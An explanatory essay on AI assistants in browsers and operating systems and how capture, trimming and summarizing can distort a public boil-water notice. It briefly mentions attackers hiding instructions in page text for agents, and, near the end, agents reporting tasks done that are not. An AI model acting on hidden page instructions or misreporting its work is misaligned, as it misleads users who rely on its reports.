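# AI agents built into operating systems and browsers: does going directly to a source still avoid AI?

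## What going directly to a source used to guarantee

Phones, computers and web browsers now come with artificial intelligence (AI) that can search, read, summarize and act for the person using them. People who distrust an answer from one of these systems are usually told to go directly to the source. The source is the original text, recording or person that a claim comes from, such as a city's notice or a newspaper's article. This advice works only if the route to the source avoids the AI that gave the doubtful answer. For most of the web's history the route more or less did avoid it, and few people had reason to ask how.

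Going directly to a source involves two pieces of software, the operating system and the browser. An operating system, such as Windows or Android, runs the device. It starts other programs, divides the memory and the screen among them, and delivers their notifications. A browser fetches and displays web pages. Together they form the interface layer, through which a person finds and sees nearly everything on a device.

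A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, and it writes by adding one small piece of text at a time. An assistant is a language model that a company has built into the interface layer to answer questions, summarize or rewrite text. An agent is an assistant that also takes actions, such as opening pages, clicking and filling in forms, and an agentic browser is a browser with an agent built in. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of a person who asks an agent to find the best sushi restaurant nearby and book a table for when their calendar is free. To carry out this request, the agent has to visit websites the person never named, read the person's location and calendar, and change a record on the restaurant's server.

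### A resident and a boil-water notice

Suppose a resident hears about a problem with the tap water and asks the assistant on her phone what to do. The assistant tells her to boil the water for one minute. She doesn't trust the answer, so she types the city's web address and looks for its notice.

Her doubt is reasonable, because what she should do depends on small details. In *Drinking Water Advisories*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends keeping water at a full boil for one minute, or three minutes above 6,500 feet. The City of Ann Arbor's *Boil Water Advisory* tells residents to boil it for at least five minutes. An assistant that repeated the CDC's guidance in Ann Arbor would give a sensible answer that contradicted the city's instruction.

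Getting the type of notice wrong would be worse. Officials also issue "do not drink" notices, typically when the water may contain chemicals or toxins, and boiling does not make that water safe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California city faces water contamination scare after alarm indicates a tank trespasser* (2026), San Luis Obispo sent such a notice to 516 homes after an alarm showed that someone had lifted the hatch on a storage tank. The city warned that boiling, freezing, filtering or adding chlorine would not help.

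Place and date matter too. The City of Atlanta's *Boil Water Advisory* (2026), issued on a Friday, covered only the downtown corridor, and the city lifted it at 7:30 the next morning. After that, any answer based on Friday's text was out of date.

AI answers do get local facts of this kind wrong. PPC Land's *Google AI Overview forces Anna Mae's bakery to deny fake July 31* describes how one of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, merged two businesses that shared a name, so that a bakery had to deny it was closing. Google says it tells people in the overviews when they should verify the information, but Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, in the Guardian, reports that the company plays down those warnings on medical questions.

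US law, by contrast, closely regulates the notice itself. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Notification of Drinking Water Violations* (2000), a water system must notify people of the most urgent hazards within 24 hours. The notice must contain whichever of ten elements apply, including who is at risk, what they should do, when the system expects to fix the problem and a phone number. It must not contain language that "nullifies the purpose of the notice". The rule places these duties on the water system and none on a company whose software later shortens the text.

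The same rule doesn't require the notice to be on a website. For urgent hazards, it lists broadcast media, posting in conspicuous places, hand delivery and any other method that the supervising agency approves in writing. In practice, many residents have to look for the notice themselves. After many Atlanta residents missed a holiday-weekend advisory, Axios' *Council members blast delays in boil water advisory alerts* (2026) reported that officials had told the city council that the city's alert system had a 6% adoption rate.

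### Five stages from the city to the resident

There are five stages from the city's notice to the resident boiling water: finding the page's address, fetching the page, displaying it, reading it and acting on it. Here is how each stage works without AI.

The resident copies the city's web address from her water bill. This is direct navigation, which means reaching a page by typing its address or opening a bookmark, without a search or a recommendation. In most browsers the address bar doubles as a search box. Addyo's *How modern browsers work* explains that the browser first has to work out whether the typed text is an address or a search query. If she types "city water notice", a search engine picks the pages she sees, but no search takes place if she types the full address. The browser may check the address against a blocklist of known phishing sites, and it then looks up the numerical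 address of the city's server.

The browser connects to the server, checks that the server can prove its right to the city's domain name, and downloads the page over an encrypted connection.

The browser turns the downloaded files into letters and images on the screen. The layout instructions that came with the files set the size, color and position of the text, but they don't change the city's wording.

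The resident reads the notice herself. She finds her street on the list, checks the date and notes how long to boil the water. She may misread something, but the mistake would be her own, and she could catch it by rereading the text.

**Acting on it.** She boils the water, or phones the number on the notice if something is unclear. No software acts on her behalf.

After these steps, the resident knows that the words on her screen are the ones the city's server sent. They may still be false, because the city may have tested the wrong pipe or forgotten to update the page. Going directly to the source removed the risk that somebody between the city and the resident had changed the message. Most of the technical work behind that assurance happens at the fetching stage.

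### What encryption protects, and where it stops

Connections to addresses that begin with "https" use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard method of encrypting traffic between a browser and a website. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* specifies that, even if an attacker controls the whole network in between, the browser should be able to authenticate the server, only the two endpoints should be able to see the data, and nobody should be able to modify it without detection.

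The connection opens with a handshake. The browser sends a list of the encryption methods it supports and, usually, its half of a key exchange. The server replies with its own half, and both sides use the two halves to compute the same secret keys. The server then sends a certificate, which links its domain name to a public key, and a signature over the whole exchange so far. Only the holder of the matching private key could have made that signature. A final check value confirms that the handshake arrived intact. According to Mozilla's *Populating the page*, the current version of the protocol needs one round trip to the server before the browser can request the page, while the previous version needed two.

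Basques, in *Why HTTPS matters*, mentions internet providers that inject advertisements into pages on their way to the reader. With TLS, the connection's integrity check would fail if a provider added a sentence to the boil-water notice.

TLS has limits at the website's end. *Understanding the Limitations of HTTPS* (2018), a post on text/plain by a developer who has worked on Microsoft's browsers, describes several. A certificate usually shows only that its owner controls a domain name, so a fraudster can get a valid one for a name that looks like the city's. If an intruder has broken into the server, TLS will deliver the intruder's text just as securely. The encryption may also cover only part of the route. In the post's example, a website used Cloudflare, a company that relays pages for other sites. The connection from the reader to Cloudflare was secure, but the one from Cloudflare to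 the website's server was not, and a visitor had no way to tell.

The limit at the reader's end matters more here. The browser is one of the two endpoints and has to decrypt a page before displaying it, after which TLS no longer protects the page. Google's *Content scripts* explains that browser extensions, the small add-on programs people install to block ads or check spelling, can already read and change the pages a browser visits. If an extension changed "five minutes" to "one minute", the browser would still correctly mark the connection as secure, because the change happened after the page was decrypted. text/plain makes the same point about malware in the operating system.

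An assistant in the browser or the operating system can also come between the decrypted page and the reader. It doesn't need a flaw in the encryption, because it handles the page after decryption.

### What an AI can do along the way

AI mediation is any point between source and reader at which an AI model selects, rewrites, withholds or acts on information. The model selects when it chooses which pages or passages the reader gets. It rewrites when it rewords the content, for example to shorten, simplify or translate it. It withholds when it keeps something back, such as a page it has classed as unsafe or a street list it has left out of a summary. It acts when it does something in the reader's place, such as submitting a form. A single summary can involve selecting, withholding and rewriting, since the model chooses what to keep, drops the rest and rewords what remains.

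| Stage | What an AI could do to the boil-water notice |
|---|---|
| Finding the address | Select a different page, such as last year's notice |
| Fetching the page | Open the page itself and pass on only part of it |
| Displaying it | Rewrite the text, or fold it away behind a summary |
| Reading it | Answer "is my street affected?" in the resident's place |
| Acting on it | Order bottled water, or forward the notice to a neighbor |

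It also matters whether mediation is on-request, as when the user presses a summarize button, or automatic, as when a notification arrives already summarized. A resident who presses the button knows that she is reading a summary and can usually scroll back to the original. With automatic mediation, she may not know that there was a longer text. The distinction is sometimes unclear, because a feature that someone switched on months ago and forgot behaves much like one that nobody chose.

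Some boil-water notices already come with AI, both unrequested and on request. NewsBreak's *Boil water advisory for 400–457 Saint George Rd*, a local alert affecting an estimated ten customers, gave readers an unrequested summary, "summarized and organized with AI tools, which can make mistakes", and pointed them to the official map. On-request AI can also appear at the source itself. The City of Bellevue's *Boil Water Notices* page has a chatbot, with a warning that it may occasionally answer incorrectly. A resident who typed in Bellevue's web address could read the city's own text and ignore the chatbot. The city also offers its information flyer in eight languages besides English, so many residents can do without machine translation.

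### The objection that browsers always mediated

Someone who knows how browsers work may object that none of this is new. Search engines have always selected pages by ranking them. Blocklists withhold whole sites, and ad blockers withhold parts of pages. Reader modes strip a page down to its main text, and machine translation replaces every sentence in it. W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026), a working draft from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, says that software acting for a user "must mediate between the Web and its user". It also says browsers are expected to try to identify pages that attack their visitors, for example so that they can block them or warn the user. It puts search engines and generative AI systems in the same category as browsers, with the same duties of protection, honesty and loyalty to the user.

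No page ever reached a reader untouched, as the objection says, but a language model differs first in that it adds new wording. A search engine can rank the city's notice too low for readers to find, and an ad blocker can hide a banner by mistake, but the text left on the screen is still the city's. A model can produce the sentence "boil for one minute" when the notice contains no such sentence. Machine translation is harder to classify, because it has always produced new sentences and current systems rest on models of the same family. It makes most sense to count it as AI mediation that people got used to early.

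The output can also vary from one run to the next. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text, and the software running it commonly picks at random among the likely ones. Two neighbors who ask the same question about the same notice may therefore get different answers, and neither can reproduce what the other saw. Search results also vary with the time and the searcher's location, so the difference is partly one of degree.

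Many ad blockers are also easier to inspect than language models. They work from published lists of filters, so a patient person can find the line that removed a banner. No such line makes a language model leave out street names, because its behavior comes from billions of learned numbers. Testing can show how often it omits them, but not that it never will. This contrast is strong for filter lists and reader modes but much weaker for search ranking, which companies keep secret and which also relies on learned models.

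Browsers and assistants also differ in accountability. *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story*, by mnot, argues that browsers balance the interests of users against those of websites, that standards bodies negotiate the trade-offs in the open, and that users who dislike the result can switch browsers. This fairly describes how browsers limit what a website can do to a computer, but it probably fits assistants less well. The W3C draft, which neither the consortium nor its members have formally endorsed, notes that browser makers add proprietary features around the standards they implement. A company can also decide how its assistant shortens a public notice without consulting anybody.

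When a blocklist stops the city's page, the resident usually gets a warning and knows to phone instead. But if an assistant changes "five minutes" to "one minute", she sees a complete, confidently worded instruction and no sign that she should keep looking.

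## Where AI assistants are installed and what they can read

The resident who types in her city's web address is most likely using Chrome. StatCounter, which estimates browser use from visits to a large sample of websites, put Chrome's worldwide share at 69.65% from January to June 2026. Google has built its assistant, Gemini, into Chrome, and Microsoft has built Copilot into its browser, Edge. Apple, Google and Microsoft have also built assistants into their operating systems. Many people who check an AI answer will therefore do so on a device that already has an assistant.

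An installed assistant affects a reader more when it can read more of the device's contents, offers answers without being asked, or takes over the address or search bar.

### Assistants in the browser

Gemini in Chrome opens in a side panel next to the web page. It can use the content of the current tab to answer questions, and the user can add other open tabs, for instance to compare three hotels. Google opened the feature to desktop users in the United States in September 2025 and has since extended it to Android phones and more countries. In January 2026 it added an agent called auto browse, initially for paying subscribers in the United States. The agent asks for confirmation before sensitive steps such as a purchase. Users can remove the Gemini button from the toolbar or turn the feature off in the browser's settings.

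Copilot in Edge answers questions about the open page in a side pane, and a setting controls whether it may use the page's content. In July 2025 Microsoft introduced Copilot Mode, an optional setting that lets the assistant read all open tabs. It later added an agent that can carry out tasks on websites.

Comet is an agentic browser that the AI search company Perplexity built around its assistant. Perplexity released it to its highest-paying subscribers in July 2025 and made it free that October. The assistant can read open pages, work across tabs, and use an email account and a calendar if the user connects them. The simplest way to avoid it is to use a different browser.

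In all three browsers, the web page normally appears unaltered in the main window, with the assistant's text beside it. A resident who opens the city's notice and ignores the panel reads what she would have read five years ago. In Comet, typing the full web address still opens the city's page, but text that isn't an address, such as "city water notice", goes by default to Perplexity, which replies with an AI-written answer as well as links.

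### The short life of ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI had no browser or operating system in which to install ChatGPT, so it built a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, and released it for Macs in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, free users could download it on the first day, paying users also got a preview of an agent, and versions for Windows, iPhones and Android were "coming soon". Atlas opened on a ChatGPT search bar, but people could still go directly to a site. When someone typed the address of a holiday rental site, the browser suggested that site's own pages.

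OpenAI never released the other versions of Atlas. In July 2026 it announced that it would close the browser, and in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* it gave users about 30 days, until August 9, to export their bookmarks and save pages.

Other OpenAI products still do most of what Atlas did, and BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* lists them. The ChatGPT desktop app now contains a browser with tabs, downloads and support for password managers. An extension adds ChatGPT to Chrome in a panel called Side Chat, and OpenAI has promised support for other browsers. OpenAI's agents also have a cloud browser, which runs on the company's servers.

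OpenAI's James Sun explained the closure of Atlas in posts on X, which BGR summarizes. The team had found it much harder to get people to change their browser than to build the features into the browser they already used. He added that the company's strengths were its models and agents, not browser development. This is the company's own explanation, given to users who were unhappy with the decision. Atlas also ran only on Macs, so OpenAI never tested whether most computer users would switch. Still, the explanation fits Chrome's market share, and it suggests that the owner of a popular browser has a large advantage in getting people to use its assistant.

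People who stayed with Chrome to avoid an AI browser can now have assistants from two companies in it, though the second requires installing an extension. The cloud browser changes more about how people reach a source. If an agent uses it to open the boil-water notice, the encrypted connection from the city's website ends at OpenAI's server. The resident then depends on OpenAI to pass the page on intact, just as she depended on the assistant whose answer she doubted.

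When OpenAI retired its Atlas browser, it did not automatically delete the "browser memories" Atlas kept about users, which are separate from the memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* says that deleting ChatGPT conversations does not delete these memories, and that former users shouldn't assume uninstalling Atlas does.

### Why an operating-system assistant reaches further

For security, phones normally prevent one app from opening another's files or seeing its screen. An assistant in a browser can therefore read web pages and any accounts the user has connected to it, but not a text message that arrives in a different app. The operating system draws every app's screen and runs the microphone and camera, so an assistant built into it can read content from different apps if the system's maker allows it.

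The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for large digital platforms, examined Android in 2026 because rival AI companies could not get the access that Gemini had. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes 11 Android features for starting an assistant, giving it context, letting it act and giving it the computing resources to do so.

Gemini can start when the user says "Hey Google", even with the screen off. Apps can add data they store on the phone to a central Android index, which an assistant can search without querying each app separately. Android also offers a continuous stream of what the microphone and camera pick up and what the screen and speakers put out.

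Some of these features work without a request. Magic Cue, a Google feature, suggests information it predicts the user needs. In the Commission's example, a user's partner sends a message asking about a flight, and the user sees the flight number from an email without searching for it. The same automatic mediation could happen with a public notice. If a neighbor asked whether their street was affected, such a feature might offer a line from yesterday's email, even though the city had since updated its page.

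Gemini can act in apps in two ways. With App Functions, a developer lists the tasks an assistant may perform in an app, such as sending a message or creating a note. Computer Control opens an app in a separate virtual window, looks at the contents and imitates a person's taps and typing, without needing such a list. Gemini can read a shopping list in one app and order each item in a supermarket's app while the user does something else.

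According to the Commission, many of these features were "almost exclusively available to Gemini". The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) notes that Google's own services also accessed the phone's sensors with reduced consent steps and privacy indicators, while other companies' apps had to ask for consent at each use. Android users can choose a different default assistant in the settings, or none, but a replacement will not be able to do everything Gemini does until the EU's measures take effect.

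### Siri AI and Copilot in Windows

Apple rebuilt Siri for iOS 27, the iPhone operating system it put into beta testing in June 2026 and planned to release that fall. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* describes an assistant that can search a person's emails, text messages, files, photos and notes. If a user asks for a door code that someone texted them, Siri finds the message and extracts the code. It can also read what is on the screen, so a user can say "Summarize this" in any app.

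A component called the orchestrator coordinates this work. It can use the Spotlight index, which holds material from every app that contributes to it, and an "app toolbox", which identifies the app functions that might help with a request. Siri can then reply to an email or move a meeting, but only in apps whose developers have added support. Computer Control on Android can work through an app's ordinary screens, so it depends less on developers.

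Siri also answers general questions from the web. Before iOS 27, swiping down on an iPhone opened Spotlight, a search box for apps, files and websites. In iOS 27 the same gesture opens "Search or Ask", which accepts both searches and questions for Siri. A resident who types "boil water notice" there may get a short written response instead of the list of results she used to get. She can avoid this by opening her browser and typing the city's web address.

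MacRumors reports that Apple used the technologies behind Google's Gemini to develop the latest generation of its own models, which power Siri. Answers from an iPhone and an Android phone may therefore rest on related technology, so one may not be an independent check on the other.

Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later and initially works only in English. Apple said it would not offer it in China, or on iPhones and iPads in the European Union at launch, although Macs in the EU would have it. Siri AI is part of Apple Intelligence, a group of AI features that Apple has switched on by default on compatible iPhones since early 2025. Users can turn Apple Intelligence off in the settings. Chawake (November 2026) reported in *Apple’s AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead* that Apple was working on an AI agent, and warned that the company's slow release cycle could leave Siri behind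 its rivals.

Microsoft has spread similar abilities across several Windows features. The Copilot app answers questions, and its Vision feature can view a window or the whole desktop when the user shares it. Recall, which runs only on certain newer computers, regularly saves screenshots so that the user can search for something seen earlier. It covers nearly every app, as Siri's index does, but stays off until the user turns it on.

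| Product | Where it sits | What it can read | Whether it acts | Default, and how to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Side panel in the browser | The open page and tabs the user shares | Yes, with auto browse | Button appears where Google offers the feature; unpin it or turn it off in settings |
| Copilot in Edge | Side pane in the browser | The open page; other tabs with permission | Yes, in some versions | Pane is built in, wider access is optional; change the Copilot settings |
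| Comet | The browser itself | Pages, tabs, connected mail and calendar | Yes | Assistant is central to the product; use another browser |
| Gemini in Android | Operating system | Screen, sensors and data that apps share | Yes, across apps | Preset on many phones; choose another default assistant or none |
| Siri AI | Operating system | Screen, mail, messages, files, photos and notes | Yes, in apps that support it | Part of Apple Intelligence, which is on by default; turn it off in settings |
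| Copilot in Windows | App and system features | What the user shares; with Recall, past screens | To a limited extent | App comes with many computers, Recall is off; uninstall the app |

### Whittaker's objection and Apple's answer

Meredith Whittaker, president of Signal, which runs an encrypted messaging app, argued at the South by Southwest conference in March 2025 that agents with this much access threaten the security of the whole device. Her example was an agent that finds a concert, buys the tickets, puts the date in a calendar and tells the user's friends. It would need access to the browser, a credit card, the calendar and the messaging app. She said it would need nearly full control of the system and would probably handle all that data unencrypted. She also expected the data to go to a company's servers, because models powerful enough for the job would be too large to run on a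 phone.

Her objection is about the separation between apps. Signal encrypts a message so that only the sender's and the recipient's devices can decrypt it. If an assistant on either device reads the decrypted message, the encryption still works but no longer keeps the message between two people. Web pages sent over TLS have the same weakness.

In May 2025, Signal made its Windows app block screenshots by default so that Recall could not save people's conversations. Microsoft had not given developers a suitable way to keep an app out of Recall, so Signal used a Windows setting meant for protecting copyrighted video.

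Apple tries to address such worries by limiting where the data goes. Siri handles some requests entirely on the phone and sends others to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple introduced in 2024. Apple says these servers use a person's data only to fulfill the request, don't keep it afterwards, and don't let Apple staff access it. Apple also publishes the servers' software for outside researchers to inspect, and the phone is supposed to refuse to send data to a server running any other software.

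These commitments are stronger than a promise in a privacy policy because researchers can check some of them. They address much of Whittaker's point about servers. All of the servers used to be Apple's own machines in its own data centers, but MacRumors reports that Apple is extending the system to Nvidia hardware in Google Cloud. Apple says the data remains inaccessible to outsiders there too.

Apple's protections don't address the other half of her objection, that a single assistant can read across apps that used to be separate. Siri's index of mail and messages depends on that access. Privacy also doesn't make an answer accurate. Apple could keep the resident's question confidential and Siri could still give her the wrong boiling time.

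### Who decides which assistant gets this position

The company that owns the operating system decides which features other companies' apps may use. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that most people carry only one phone. A rival assistant can reach them only through that phone, so its developer needs the cooperation of a company that usually has its own assistant. Even a better model won't help the rival if users can't wake it by voice or if it can't read the screen.

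The EU has tried to change this with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places special duties on the largest platforms. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission issued binding measures on how Google must open Android to competing AI services (*Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device.

Google must give rivals free access to the 11 features, and the access must work as well as its own. It must do this by the release of Android 18, its next major version, or by August 1, 2027 at the latest. It gets another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Rivals must get any new abilities Google adds to the features at the same time as Gemini.

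Google is not allowed to choose who gets access to six of the features. Any app can ask the user for the continuous stream from the microphone, camera and screen, using the same consent prompts as Google's own AI services. Google may require certification for the other five: the index of app data, proactive suggestions, actions inside apps, screen automation and control of system settings. The Hacker News reports that a certified assistant will be able to read and draft Gmail messages, retrieve content from Google Drive, read and write text messages, and place phone calls.

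Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticizes the certification scheme, arguing that the five restricted features are the ones most valuable to a competitor because they let an assistant perceive what is happening and act on it. Google writes the criteria and approves the outside bodies that apply them. One permitted criterion is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is harder for a regulator to test than a technical specification. The article also describes the scheme as hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier decision on Apple, in which it said a platform owner should not have discretion over which third parties benefit.

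Sources disagree about how much power this leaves Google. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google is in charge of revoking certifications. The Hacker News reads the measures as forbidding Google to revoke an assistant's certification, but allowing it to remove the body that granted it. Google can also suspend an assistant temporarily if it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users. Some gatekeeping seems justified, since an app that can read messages and imitate taps could do a great deal of damage, but Google has a conflict of interest because it also makes the leading competitor to these assistants.

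Google has appealed to the EU's General Court. Its senior director of competition, Oliver Bethell, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*). Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Google also asked the court for interim relief, or temporary measures while the case continues.

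Google's security argument overlaps with Whittaker's, but hers also applies to Gemini. The EU's measures address unequal access by giving more companies access, so European users may soon be able to let several assistants read their screens, though each will need the user's consent. Phone makers can still preinstall an assistant and make it the default, and the Commission expressly says they can earn money from that placement.

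### What the US court said about AI defaults

Google paid phone and browser makers to make its search engine the default. In a case that covered those payments, a US federal court found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google* says the company had handled about 90% of US searches for years. Chatbots had begun to compete with search engines by the time the court decided on remedies. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta explained that the remedies had to cover AI products too, so that Google could not use its dominance in search to win the market for them.

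The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), entered on December 5, restricts Google's deals with makers of devices sold in the United States. Google may not require a phone maker to install Gemini in order to get Google Play, its app store, or pay a manufacturer to leave out a rival's AI product. It may still pay for Gemini to be the default, but each agreement must end within a year.

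One clause names Apple and allows Google to pay to be the default search engine or AI product in Safari, Siri or Spotlight, the iPhone's built-in search. Google can't make payment for one of these positions depend on getting another, and Apple must stay free to promote competitors. The clause is about defaults, but Google's contribution to Apple's models puts its technology in Siri even if Gemini is not the default under its own name.

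The government wanted the definition of an AI product to cover anything using generative AI, but the judge thought this would take in a nearly unlimited range of software. He limited it to products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics from publicly available information. That covers Gemini but probably not a feature that only summarizes someone's own email, so companies can bundle some kinds of AI mediation without being subject to these rules.

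The court had also rejected stronger measures, including a ban on payments for default positions, a forced sale of Chrome and a required screen on which users choose their own search engine. The rules on distribution don't oblige anyone to offer a phone or browser without an assistant. Google may deliver its search app, Google Assistant and its AI products in a single package, as long as the manufacturer can disable the ones it declines to license. That provision doesn't cover the person who buys the phone.

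These terms may change because both sides have appealed. They asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026 (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). A group of states wants the appeals court to stop Google from paying for the default search position on phones. The states argued in a filing that Google could otherwise use the profits of its past conduct to buy future defaults (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). If they succeed, phone makers will still choose which assistant to install, but Google won't be able to pay them to preset its search engine.

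## How an assistant turns a page into an answer or an action

Assistants from different companies handle a web page in roughly the same way. Ordinary software around the model captures the page, shortens it, adds the company's instructions and some information about the user, and sends the result to the model. The model then writes an answer or, if it is part of an agent, chooses an action. It never works from the page exactly as the resident would see it, and every step can drop part of the city's notice or add something the city never wrote.

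### Capturing the page

A website sends its pages as HTML, code that contains the text and instructions for arranging it. The browser turns this code into a tree called the Document Object Model (DOM), in which a table, for example, branches into rows and the rows into cells. It also builds a simpler accessibility tree for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. Software can give a model either tree, the text alone, or a screenshot.

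*TimeWarp* (2026) shows an early Wikipedia home page as HTML, as an accessibility tree and as a screenshot. A link that takes several lines of HTML takes one or two in the accessibility tree. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, gives a more extreme example, a form field for "Total Weight (kg)" that needs more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the accessibility tree.

The accessibility tree depends on how well a website labels its contents. Vardanyan, whose company makes a browser agent, found that even well-known form builders leave buttons unlabeled. Some sites also put explanatory notes at the end of the page's code, with nothing to connect a note to the item it explains. Preparing the tree for a model can remove more information. According to *Region4Web* (2026), the research toolkit BrowserGym removes unnamed containers that group related items, which leaves a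 flat list. If a city put its "boil" streets in a yellow box and its "do not drink" streets in a red one, with only the colors to tell them apart, the model could receive a single list of streets.

A screenshot keeps colors and layout but usually shows only what is on the screen. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) explains that an agent using screenshots may have to scroll and look again to find a button lower down. An agent using the DOM can also receive text that is off-screen or hidden from human readers, and attackers can use hidden text to give it instructions. Screenshots work less well for charts, because the DOM can contain exact values that, as *VACP* (2026) notes, a picture cannot convey. Neither tree helps much with Google Sheets or the design program Figma, which draw most of their content on a canvas, an area whose individual parts don't appear in the trees.

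Chrome can record several of these forms at once. A file in Chromium (2023), the open-source code Google builds Chrome on, defines a capture that can hold the page's text, its accessibility tree, a screenshot, a PDF copy and a separate tree of the page's content. The content tree records an image as a caption and the website it came from, and a canvas as a width and a height. The format also lets Chrome leave out parts of a page that come from other websites.

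The file lists what Chrome can record, but it doesn't show what Google sends with a particular question. If Google sent only the content tree, the model could receive just a caption in place of a map of affected streets. If the city had embedded the map from a mapping company's website, the model might not receive even the caption.

Capture can also include private material, because the user is already signed in to sites in the browser. *Google Uses Chrome to Supply Context to Gemini Chat*, by the search marketing agency Dejan, describes opening an online bank, asking Gemini for the account balance and getting the correct figure. It adds that Chrome leaves passwords out. According to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*, Gemini can also go beyond the open tab when the user is viewing a Google Doc, and consult the whole document through the user's account. An assistant that fetches pages without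 the reader's login may receive only a sign-in form or the opening paragraph of a subscriber-only article.

Assistants capture similar material outside the browser. On a Mac, ChatGPT can attach what OpenAI calls an Appshot, which combines a screenshot of the front window with any text the app makes available.

### Trimming the capture and adding to it

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and longer inputs cost more and take longer to process. Vardanyan adds that a model may lose track of the relevant items in a long history. Developers therefore have the software remove what they think the model doesn't need. In Chromium's *Disable include geometry for the AI data page context APC*, a developer stopped one kind of capture from including the positions of items on the page because they made the capture larger and were "likely not needed".

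Dejan reports that Chrome extracted 471 items from a typical home page and passed 198 of them to Gemini, dropping containers that only arranged other items. The reader would lose very little without those containers. But the agency worked out part of its account by asking Gemini what it had received, and a model can make up such an answer.

Software can cut off the text of a long page at a fixed length, which loses the end. It can also split the text into passages and send the model only those that seem relevant to the question, but the model may then get a rule from one passage and miss the exception in another.

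The company then adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally doesn't see. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) includes one written for a research agent. It describes the model as "a precise browser automation agent", explains what an accessibility tree is, and requires the model to reply with its next actions in a fixed format. The system prompt of a consumer product might limit summaries to three sentences, which makes it easy to leave out exceptions.

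The software may also add the earlier conversation and personal details to the model's input. Google says in *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* that its agent takes account of a person's preferences, instructions and previously shared details. Two neighbors who ask about the same notice may therefore give the model different inputs, and the model also picks its words partly at random, so their answers can differ.

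The model writes its answer from this whole bundle and from what it learned in training, and sentences from the two look alike. Suppose a city posts a notice telling residents to boil their water but doesn't specify how long. The model may add "for one minute", because the CDC recommends it and many websites repeat this. That might be good advice, but the resident would think it came from the city.

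According to Dejan, Google's software labels the page's text as outside material and numbers each block so that an answer can cite it. The citation makes the passage easier to find, but the passage may not support the answer.

### How an exception disappears

Here is an invented notice, including its map.

> **Boil water notice, June 3**
>
> Boil tap water for five minutes before drinking it, unless your street is marked red on the map.
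>
> *(A map of the town shows two streets in red, with the caption "Streets affected".)*
>
> On June 2 we found bacteria in a sample from the east reservoir. We are flushing the pipes and will test again on Friday.
>
> On the red streets (Harbor Road and Quay Street), fuel has leaked into the pipes. Boiling does not remove it. Use bottled water.

Suppose a resident of Harbor Road asks for a summary, and the assistant uses the page's text and image captions but has room for only 50 words.

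The capture turns the map into the words "Streets affected", and the red lines are gone. The heading, the instruction, the caption and the paragraph about bacteria come to 49 words, so the software cuts the last paragraph. The model now has an exception for streets "marked red on the map", but it has no map, no names of red streets and no reason for the exception. It has little use for the clause in a short summary, and might write:

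> Boil tap water for five minutes before drinking it. The city found bacteria on June 2 and will test again on Friday.

Both sentences are consistent with the notice, but the resident of Harbor Road still drinks boiled water with fuel in it. The capture and the trimming each removed something that seemed unnecessary, and together they removed everything that gave the clause its meaning.

Real assistants accept far more than 50 words, so this notice would fit easily, and a screenshot might have preserved the red lines. A page of several thousand words with a table and two maps could still lose text or visual details in the same way. Even with the entire notice, a model may drop the clause because the system prompt calls for a short answer.

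### How an agent works through a website

An agent works in a loop. The software captures the page and sends it to the model along with the task. The model returns an action, and the software carries it out, then captures the page again. This continues until the model marks the task as finished or the user has to step in.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) calls the software around the model the harness. The harness can number every item on the page, so the model only has to reply with something like "click [1582]" and the harness does the clicking. If the model works from a screenshot, it instead gives the coordinates to click.

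Suppose the resident asks an agent whether people on her street have to boil their water. The agent opens the city's home page, chooses a link called "Public works", finds two notices there and opens one. Each choice determines what text the model receives next. If it opens last year's notice, it can summarize every line correctly and still give her the wrong answer.

Agents also make mistakes that people rarely make. In October 2025, Vardanyan tested ChatGPT Atlas on calendars with cells only 24 pixels wide. It often failed to select the right day and sometimes spent several minutes trying. Some agents use screenshots with a number drawn on each clickable item, but on a crowded page the numbers overlap and become unreadable. An agent that uses the accessibility tree may click a button behind an open dialog box, because the tree doesn't always show which item is on top. Most agents work from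 occasional snapshots of a page, so they can miss a message that appears briefly. These observations predate the newest models, which may handle small targets better.

The agent can also lose information when it condenses what it has read. Captures of every page it has visited would soon fill the model's input, so Vardanyan recommends compressing them into a short history. When the agent reports back, it may be relying on that history for a notice it opened ten steps earlier, and if the history omits the exception for red streets, the report will too.

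An agent can also misreport its own work. Google warns that Gemini may click the wrong link or confirm that a task is done when it isn't.

### Where the page opens

Whether the resident can catch any of these errors depends partly on which computer opens the page and whether she can see it.

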